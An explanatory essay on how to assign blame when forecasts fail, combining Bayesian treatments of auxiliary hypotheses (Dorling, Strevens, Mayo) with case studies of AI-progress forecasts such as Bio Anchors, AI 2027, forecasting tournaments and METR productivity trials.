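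The example also gives reason to doubt the assumption that E is equally probable with and without T once H is false. If translation does not require understanding, a program might succeed by some shortcut, which her theory allows. But if her theory is also false, a program might instead succeed by understanding the novel. Suppose this added possibility makes E twice as probable. With r = 0.02, measured against the higher of the two probabilities, the probability of her theory falls to about 0.81 instead of 0.897.

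The assumption can fail in the theory's favour too. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The result had the expected form but was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could find a fault in the calculation or a disturbance that would explain it. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support for the theory. Dorling estimates that if magnetism had some other source, the chance of such a result was well under one in a thousand. (Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.) Similarly, if a surprising AI ability forecast for 2027 arrives in 2029, the forecast was wrong about the date, but the outcome may still make the theory behind it more probable if rival theories gave no reason to expect the ability at all.

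### Forecasts that left some room for the outcome

So far T and H together have ruled the outcome out, but few forecasts about AI are that strict. Let q be the probability of E if both claims are true, on the same scale as r. The likelihood ratio for T becomes:

(1 + q × odds on H) / (1 + r × odds on H)

The likelihood ratio for H becomes q × P(T) + r × P(not-T).

If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a 10% chance, q is 0.1. With the usual starting values and r = 1, T falls to 0.805 instead of 0.783, and H falls to 0.222 instead of 0.130. Both claims fall a little less because the forecaster may have been unlucky.

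With r = 0.02, T rises from 0.9 to about 0.91 even though the forecast failed. The outcome had a 10% chance under the theory and the auxiliary assumption, but only a 2% chance under the theory's rivals and the same assumption. By the formula, T rises whenever q is greater than r. So a critic who points out that a 90% forecast failed has not yet shown that the failure counts against the theory behind it. It would help to know how probable the outcome was under the critic's own theory.

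Because q and r are relative to the probability of E when H is false, a forecaster has to divide her own probabilities by that number before using the formula. If she gave E a 10% chance with both claims true, and thinks it would have had a 50% chance with H false, then q is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

### Strevens's formula

In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), the philosopher Michael Strevens rejects the standard solution, arguing that it begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution. Dorling's calculation needs probabilities for the outcome when T is true and H is false, and when T is false and H is true. But a sceptic doubts that there is any principled way to say how an outcome bears on a theory once its auxiliary assumptions are in doubt, so starting with those probabilities assumes an answer to the question the sceptic is raising.

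Strevens instead asks what follows merely from learning that T and H are not both true. His formula is:

new P(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(H if T)) / (1 − P(T) × P(H if T))

"P(H if T)" means the probability of H, assuming T is true. The formula removes the possibility that both claims are true and keeps the other possibilities in their original proportions. If P(T) is 0.9 and P(H if T) is 0.6, it gives 0.36 divided by 0.46, or 0.783.

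That is also Dorling's answer for r = 1, and the match is exact whenever T and H are independent, so that P(H if T) equals P(H). Strevens's new probability for T is then P(T) × P(not-H) / (1 − P(T) × P(H)), and his new probability for not-T is P(not-T) / (1 − P(T) × P(H)). Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds on T, which are the old odds multiplied by P(not-H). Dorling's formula reduces to the same thing when r is 1, because 1 / (1 + odds on H) equals P(not-H). Dorling discusses this case, which describes a crucial experiment in which T's main rival predicted the result.

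Unlike Dorling's formulas, Strevens's does not require T and H to be independent, which is useful for the translation example. If the forecaster thinks understanding is closely tied to experience of the world, she may also think a program could translate a novel without any understanding, and so give H only a 50% chance if T is true. The probability of her theory then falls to 0.818.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the formula depends on a much stronger idealisation than it seems to. An outcome such as the Moon's acceleration carries more information than the fact that T and H are not both true. The formula gives the right final probability for T only if that extra information has no bearing on T, which requires E to be exactly as probable when T is true and H is false as when T is false. In Dorling's version of the Moon case, the first probability is 1 and the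 second is about 0.41. Strevens's formula would have lowered an astronomer's confidence in Newton's theory to 0.783, well below Dorling's 0.897.

Strevens replied that they had misunderstood the formula's purpose. It isolates the part of the outcome's effect that comes from refuting the combination of T and H, and whatever else the outcome reveals about T has to be added. In the Moon case, learning that Newton's theory and H are not both true lowers the odds on the theory from 9:1 to 3.6:1. The remaining information favours the theory over its rivals by 1 to 0.41, which brings the odds back up to about 8.7:1.

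Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but it shows that Strevens's formula gives a less complete answer than it first seems to. Someone who wants to know how far to trust her theory after a failed forecast needs both steps, and the second requires r or something like it. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a paper that compares the two solutions, also prefers Dorling's. Strevens's formula is still a helpful default for someone who has no idea how the rivals would have fared, since it needs only the probabilities she held before the outcome.

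### Mayo's objection and her alternative

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that neither kind of calculation solves the problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) compares Dorling's work to a homework exercise in which the student already knows what was blamed and has to find probabilities that justify it. The exercise can also be done in reverse. If we swap T and H throughout, including in the probabilities of the outcome, H stays at 0.897 and Newton's theory drops to 0.003. The formulas work equally well in both directions, so they cannot show which set of numbers should have been used.

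Mayo also doubts the probabilities used. Giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody had thought of. The astronomer must also work out how strongly he would have expected the Moon's acceleration before he knew about it, which she calls "no mean feat".

The complaint about the 0.9 is the weaker of the two. Dorling varied the starting values and found that an astronomer who gave Newton's theory only 0.6 and H as much as 0.9 would still have blamed H. The result depends much more on r, but Dorling based his value for r on the mathematics of the rival theories, so he was not free to choose whatever value gave the answer he wanted.

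Another objection concerns the verdict on H. Dorling's astronomer ends up 99.7% sure that something was affecting the Earth's rotation, without having measured any such effect. Mayo distinguishes between having positive grounds to think an auxiliary assumption is false and merely lacking grounds to rule out an error in it. She thinks the Moon's acceleration alone shows, at best, that astronomers couldn't rule out an error in H. It gave them a reason not to blame Newton, but they needed separate evidence to blame tidal friction.

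Her alternative, error statistics, uses probability to describe how reliable a test is and does not assign probabilities to theories. A claim passes a severe test if it fits the result and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that this lets scientists test an auxiliary assumption H separately from the main theory T. If H has passed a severe test, a failed prediction can count against T. If the claim that H is false has passed one, H is to blame. If neither has passed, the scientists don't yet know what to blame.

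Mayo's example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to see whether its gravity bent their light as Albert Einstein predicted. One set of results disagreed with his prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed Einstein, argued that a distorted mirror was responsible. His belief did not help his case and, if anything, made Newton's supporters more suspicious. According to Mayo, the case against the mirror rested on a detailed analysis of the data, which people could check whatever they thought of Einstein.

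Dorling's second formula mixes the two questions, because the new odds on H depend on P(not-T). People who agree about everything except T will therefore disagree about H after the outcome. With r = 1 and P(H) = 0.6, someone who gave T a probability of 0.9 ends up at 0.13 for H, and someone who gave it 0.5 ends up at 0.43. Mayo regards this as bias. A Bayesian would say that consistency requires it, because anyone who is surer of T has more reason to look for the error elsewhere. In the translation example, the forecaster and her critics may draw opposite conclusions about whether translation needs understanding, even though each reasons correctly from their own starting probabilities. Gershman uses a similar calculation to explain why strong beliefs are so hard to change.

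Gregory Wheeler replied to Mayo in 2000 that her method sets a condition it cannot meet. It allows scientists to blame the main theory only if every auxiliary assumption behind the prediction has passed a severe test. Predictions usually depend on many such assumptions, and if even one remains untested, scientists can't blame the theory. Mayo can accept part of this, since she considers it an advantage that her approach doesn't promise a verdict for every failure. But a theory of intelligence may go untested for decades if its defenders can always point to one more unchecked assumption.

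The two approaches are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. A good separate test of H gives the forecaster a reason to change her probability for H, which changes how much the failure counts against T. Suppose such a test had raised P(H) from 0.6 to 0.95 before the program appeared. With r = 1, the probability of her theory would then fall from 0.9 to 0.31 instead of 0.783. The test also gives her evidence to show critics who do not share her starting probabilities, which is what Mayo found missing. Until someone runs a decisive test, she can use the formula to decide how much to believe T when she makes her next forecast.

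### Finding the rival share

Dorling's analysis depends on r, the hardest of its numbers to justify. It is an average over every theory that could be true if T is false, including theories nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the probability of evidence on this collection of alternatives "utterly intractable", because estimating it would require predicting the future of science. He preferred to compare two specific theories, since the unknown alternatives then cancel out. This comparison shows which theory gained support relative to the other, but not how much to believe either.

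Dorling could argue from the equations of the known rivals, but few theories of intelligence have such equations, and many of their supporters have never said what their theory implies about a given task. The best substitute is probably to use forecasts that supporters of rival theories made before the outcome, and weight each one by how plausible the theory is. These forecasts also depend on the supporters' own auxiliary assumptions and inputs, so they are only a rough guide. Explanations offered afterwards are much less useful, because almost any theory can be made to fit a known result.

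Suppose the forecaster divides her belief in the alternatives to her theory three ways. Half goes to theories that gave the program an 80% chance of translating the novel, assuming that translation needs understanding. Another 30% goes to theories that gave it a 5% chance. The last 20% goes to theories that nobody has proposed, and she has no idea what chance they would give it. The known theories contribute 0.4 and 0.015 to r, and the unknown ones contribute between 0 and 0.2, so r is between 0.415 and 0.615. If the outcome is certain when H is false, and she starts with her usual values of 0.9 for her theory and 0.6 for H, her ignorance about the unknown theories hardly matters, because her confidence in her own theory ends up between 0.82 and 0.85.

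The value of r matters more when she was confident of the auxiliary assumption. If P(H) was 0.95, the same range for r gives her theory a probability between 0.42 and 0.50. If she knew only that r lies between 0 and 1, the probability would be between 0.31 and 0.9 with P(H) at 0.95, and between 0.783 and 0.9 with P(H) at 0.6.

Confident forecasts tend to be of this kind. If the program was almost sure to appear unless translation required understanding, a forecaster who was only 60% sure that translation required understanding could not consistently have been more than about 60% sure that the program would not appear. To be 95% sure of that, she would have had to be at least 95% sure of the assumption. So r is most important for the most confident forecasts.

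## How can the faulty part of a forecast be found?

Dorling's formulas divide the blame according to what the forecaster believed before the outcome. If she wrote her forecast as a model, meaning a set of equations that turns inputs into a date or a probability, she can also rerun it with the inputs' actual values and see whether it produces the right answer.

### Rerunning the model with the true inputs

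She should first run the model with its original inputs to confirm that it produces the forecast she published. Then she should replace her guesses with measured values wherever someone has measured an input without relying on the outcome, and run the model again. Any error that disappears came from those inputs, and any that remains came from an auxiliary assumption, the core theory or chance. If the model gives a range of dates and the true date now falls well inside it, chance is enough to explain the remaining error.

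Suppose a model predicts that AI will pass a certain test once effective computing power has grown 1,000-fold. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so an algorithm that needs half as much computation counts as a doubling.) The modeller expects growth of 4x a year, which puts the date 5 years away. Instead, growth is 10x a year, and an AI passes the test after 2 years, 3 years earlier than forecast, when effective computing power has grown only 100-fold.

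With the true growth rate, the model gives 3 years. Correcting the growth rate therefore removes 2 of the 3 years of error, which leaves 1 year for the threshold of 1,000. But the modeller could have corrected the threshold first. Growing 100-fold at 4x a year takes about 3.3 years, so in that order the threshold accounts for about 1.7 years of the error and the growth rate for only 1.3.

| | Error assigned to growth | Error assigned to the threshold |
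|---|---|---|
| Growth corrected first | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Threshold corrected first | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Both calculations are correct, but they differ on which mistake was larger. Correcting either value alone would remove the same 0.7 of a year or so, and that time is credited to whichever correction the modeller makes first. She could average the results from the two orders, which attributes about 1.65 years to growth and about 1.35 to the threshold. She could also use proportions, because in either order the faster growth cuts the waiting time to 60% of what it was and the lower threshold cuts it to 67%. Proportions work here only because the model is simple. With a more complicated model, anyone who claims that a single input caused most of the error should also try correcting the inputs in other orders.

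A better reason to correct growth first is that the modeller can measure it without knowing the date the AI passed the test. Her only evidence for the 100-fold threshold is that date, so putting the threshold into the model is bound to remove the error, whatever caused it. The lower threshold is tested only if it also helps to predict something else, such as when AI will pass a similar test.

Successful forecasts are worth rerunning as well as failed ones, because errors can cancel. If growth had been 10x a year and the AI had passed the test after 5 years, the forecast would have looked perfect. But rerunning the model with that growth rate would give 3 years, showing that the threshold was too low by a factor of 100.

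### Growth and threshold in Bio Anchors

A dispute about Bio Anchors, a well-known forecast, has the same form. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based the estimate on biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and then calculated when developers could afford that much computation. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. That date is still far off, but many people who follow the subject now think it is much too late.

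According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. *Takeoff speeds update* reruns Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model with newer data. It changes the growth rate of effective computing power from an expected value of about 2.5x a year to about 12x. Growing 1,000-fold takes seven and a half years at the lower rate and less than three at the higher rate.

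*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* puts the serious mistake in Cotra's estimate of how much computation the AI would need. Nobody can measure that amount until developers build such an AI, so rerunning the forecast with better data on growth tests only half of it.

The mistake about algorithms also shows that a wrong input can have a wrong auxiliary assumption behind it. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how quickly the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Replacing 30% with 200% repairs the forecast. But a forecaster who still assumes that progress on an old, easy task is typical will probably get the next number wrong too. (Cotra had warned that this was the part of the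 model she had spent least time on.)

### Unforeseen shifts

Economists often see a model that has worked for years suddenly fail. To explain why, Michael Clements and David Hendry split forecast errors into parts in *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and later work. These parts include random shocks, wrongly measured starting values, badly estimated parameters, flaws in the model's equations and changes in the economy after the economist fitted the model. Most of these do not easily explain a sudden failure. If a model has always left out some variable, for example, its past errors already reflect the omission, and so do the margins of error based on them. Clements and Hendry concluded that the usual cause is an unforeseen shift in the average level or growth rate of something in the model.

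Suppose a model of computing power assumes that growth always returns to an average of 4x a year, but the average rises to 10x. The model will predict too little growth every year until someone re-estimates the average. A crude rule that next year's growth will equal this year's will make one large error and then be more accurate than the model, even though it explains nothing. The model may still be right about everything except the average.

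Whether a forecast comes true does not by itself show whether the model that produced it is right. NASA planned for the crew of Apollo 13 to land on the Moon in April 1970, but they could not because an oxygen tank exploded. The failure was no reason to doubt the physics behind the planned route.

This defence has limits. If a theory of intelligence implied that growth could not exceed 4x a year, the shift to 10x counts directly against it. And if the unforeseen shift was the only problem, the model should predict correctly once someone supplies the new average. In the invented example, the prediction is still a year late even with the true growth rate, so the shift explains only part of the error.

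### Bias, information and noise

Sometimes the fault lies in the forecaster's judgement, not an equation. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a way to divide such errors into three parts, using geopolitical forecasts from four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community.

They treat each event as depending on a hidden total of everything that makes it more or less likely, and the event happens if the total is above zero. The forecaster's judgement is an imperfect reading of this total. Bias is the average amount by which her readings are too high or too low. Information is how far her readings rise and fall with the true total, measured by their covariance. Noise is the variation in her readings that has nothing to do with it. If the total has a variance of 1, these definitions imply:

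average squared error of the reading = bias² + noise + (1 − information)

Suppose a forecaster has a bias of 0.2, noise of 0.5 and information of 0.4. Her average squared error is 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.14. Removing all her bias would lower it only to 1.10, whereas halving her noise would lower it to 0.89.

Satopää and colleagues studied three things that had made forecasts in the tournaments more accurate: training in probability, working in teams, and picking the best forecasters. A substantial part of the improvement from each came from reducing noise. This was surprising for the training, because its designers had meant it to reduce bias.

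The division helps decide what to revise. A noisy forecaster needs a more consistent procedure or an average of several people's judgements, though an average will not remove an error that the whole group shares. Noise gives her little reason to change her theory. A consistent bias is a better reason to look for a false assumption. But estimating the three parts takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and someone who has only forecast the arrival of AGI has none.

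### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts publicly, in enough detail for outsiders to follow the changes. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that he and his co-authors already had timelines longer than 2027 when they published the scenario, so it was not their median forecast.

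In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each quantity, they estimated how fast it was changing relative to the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
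| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The benchmark may partly explain the first miss. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 16% of the problems, so a model could have solved every sound problem and still scored below 85%.

Another apparent miss came from a drawing error in the group's published graph of METR's time horizon at an 80% chance of success. Real progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the incorrectly drawn curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory calculated from the model to match the scenario's speed. A critic who relied on the graph would have blamed the model for a prediction it had not made. Rerunning the model with its original inputs would have revealed the mistake.

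The measured speed-up of AI research from AI was also below the scenario's forecast, mainly because its authors had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their original starting estimate was too high, so the forecast could look too fast even if it had the size of the later rise right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the 65% figure to adjust the dates. In the scenario, takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about speed.

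That assumption held up better for technology than for politics. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%, but noted that China did not seem to have consolidated its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. Running a scenario more slowly does not correct a wrong assumption about what governments will do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* also held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not.

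### From the old model to the new one

In December 2025 the group replaced the timelines model it had published alongside the scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding.

By then the old model had attracted detailed criticism. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, objected to one of its options, under which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months. The starting point therefore has little effect on the forecast. Ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44, so an AI that started with a time horizon 1,000 times shorter, and needed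 twenty doublings instead of ten, would reach the same level only 11 months later. With a constant doubling time, it would take 50 months longer.

This criticism concerns the model's structure, so correcting its inputs would not answer it. The group's long reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, defends parts of the old model but accepts that some of titotal's points were useful in developing the new one. The disagreement about accelerating growth continued after the model changed. In August 2026 the group itself described this as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, because people's different views about accelerating growth led to vastly different dates.

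### The updates of April and August 2026

The new model mainly forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

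Most of the changes were to inputs. The group adopted METR's new version of the time-horizon data and added recent AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from 3 years to 1 year. This is an auxiliary assumption because it links a benchmark result to the ability to replace engineers.

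A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes could matter. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching 3 years then takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate, and reaching 1 year at the new rate takes 44 months. If we change the doubling time first, it accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved. If we change it second, it accounts for 16. The new doubling time matters more in either order. (The group's own model is more complicated and lets the trend accelerate.)

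The evidence for the two changes differs in quality. METR's data bear directly on the doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose time horizon was also part of the new data. If he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured, he counted them twice. If he had noticed that the model was useful in ways the time horizon doesn't measure, the change was reasonable, but others will find it hard to check.

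Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the structure of their forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had begun to doubt that any particular time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so they added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months.

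This method depends heavily on an input that is hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that a METR study found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave 4x, which the group thought was probably too high. With the other numbers unchanged, the method gives 33 months for a starting uplift of 1.2x and 13 months for 4x.

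Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all three methods use the same assumptions about the growth of effective computing power, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

The update also added the time developers need to retrain an AI before it can use new algorithms. In the old model, AI benefited from them immediately, so the change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland allows for mistakes of this kind by making his own forecast later than the model's. In 2025, the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026, he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

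### A surprise in November 2026

Within three months the new model had failed in the opposite direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events 5 months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

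If a rival model had assigned this result a 20% chance, it would favour the rival by more than 5 to 1. But the measurement is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x.

Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and parameter ranges, and discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7x estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later.

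This kind of filtering can only select among futures that the model already allowed. If the equations are wrong, the few that remain may match reality on this one measure and no others. Statisticians use separate predictive checks to look for that problem. The group also used simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They considered whether wrong parameters or wrong equations explained the model's failure, but reached no firm conclusion.

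Others doubt that the earlier forecasts were too slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real research. He reports that in OpenAI's own work, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's data implied. If he is right, the forecasters were wrong to assume that benchmark results carry over to real work, and better estimates of the doubling time will not help. The August update partly answers this objection, since it had already shifted some weight from time horizons to uplift and revenue.

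Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while the November revision relied mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic. The two companies may have been progressing at different speeds, or the two measures may capture different things. Comparable figures from both companies would help settle the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that independent institutions test the assumptions of influential AI forecasting models and systematically compare their predictions with outcomes. So far the AI Futures Project has done much of this work on its own model, and its critics have had to rely on what it chose to publish.

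## What pattern do recent errors about AI progress show?

One group's errors can't show whether people who forecast AI progress tend to err in the same direction. Forecasting contests are better evidence, because many people answer the same questions and the organisers later grade the answers. In several contests since 2021, forecasters expected AI to score lower on tests than it did. But people have also expected AI to be more useful at work than it turned out to be, and an explanation has to cover both kinds of error.

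### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts in relevant fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute graded the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

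Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks: MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which tests the comprehension of long texts. Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

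| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level olympiad result in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These misses differ in size. If the benchmark figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the one achieved, the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was hardly a miss, because half of all results should land above a forecaster's median. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad was a bad miss. All four outcomes depended on progress in language models, so they may amount to little more than one surprise. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

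Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

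Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

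The institute had hoped to learn whose views about long-term risks deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. People who were very worried about AI did about as well as people who were not, so the results give neither side much reason to change its mind.

A question that resolves in 2030 may be more informative. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1, whereas it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he has not.

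### Steinhardt's contests

Earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU had also been too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared these forecasts with the best scores on 30 June 2022. The best score on MATH was 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%, and the best score on MMLU was about 68%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

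The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. Google released the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, but Eli Lifland, who took part, said that even without the limit he would very likely have put less than a 5% chance on a score that high.

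Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023. He reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. The forecasting platform Metaculus did about as well, but the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's predicted range.

He had also published his reasons, so he could check them too. He had found a total gain of 14 percentage points on MATH easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18, to 69.6%. He had named most of the sources of improvement, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data and that the next record-holder might train on less mathematical text than Minerva, as it did. These omissions shifted his forecast in opposite directions, so his good result on MATH was partly luck.

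The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also started from outdated information. They initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had missed Minerva, which had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts did not make this mistake, though he notes that they may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

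### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

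The forecast failed, but the measurement was coarse. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had together already solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Since the question was about the best score of any model, several models had a chance to score well by luck.

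The panel's spring 2026 survey asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% chance of success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

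The experts' longer-term forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. Their forecasts have the horizon doubling about every 7 months as it grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then only every two and a half to three years as it grows to 8 hours by 2030. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but this is a large gap. The superforecasters' median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2028. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

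Other recent forecasts have been much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecast was also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. The two larger misses were both underestimates. On OSWorld, which consists of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

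### Overestimates of usefulness

While models were beating forecasts on tests, AI fell short of forecasts in a trial run by METR. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Both the developers and outside experts expected AI to save time, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The trial ended weeks before AI reached gold level at the olympiad.

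METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%.

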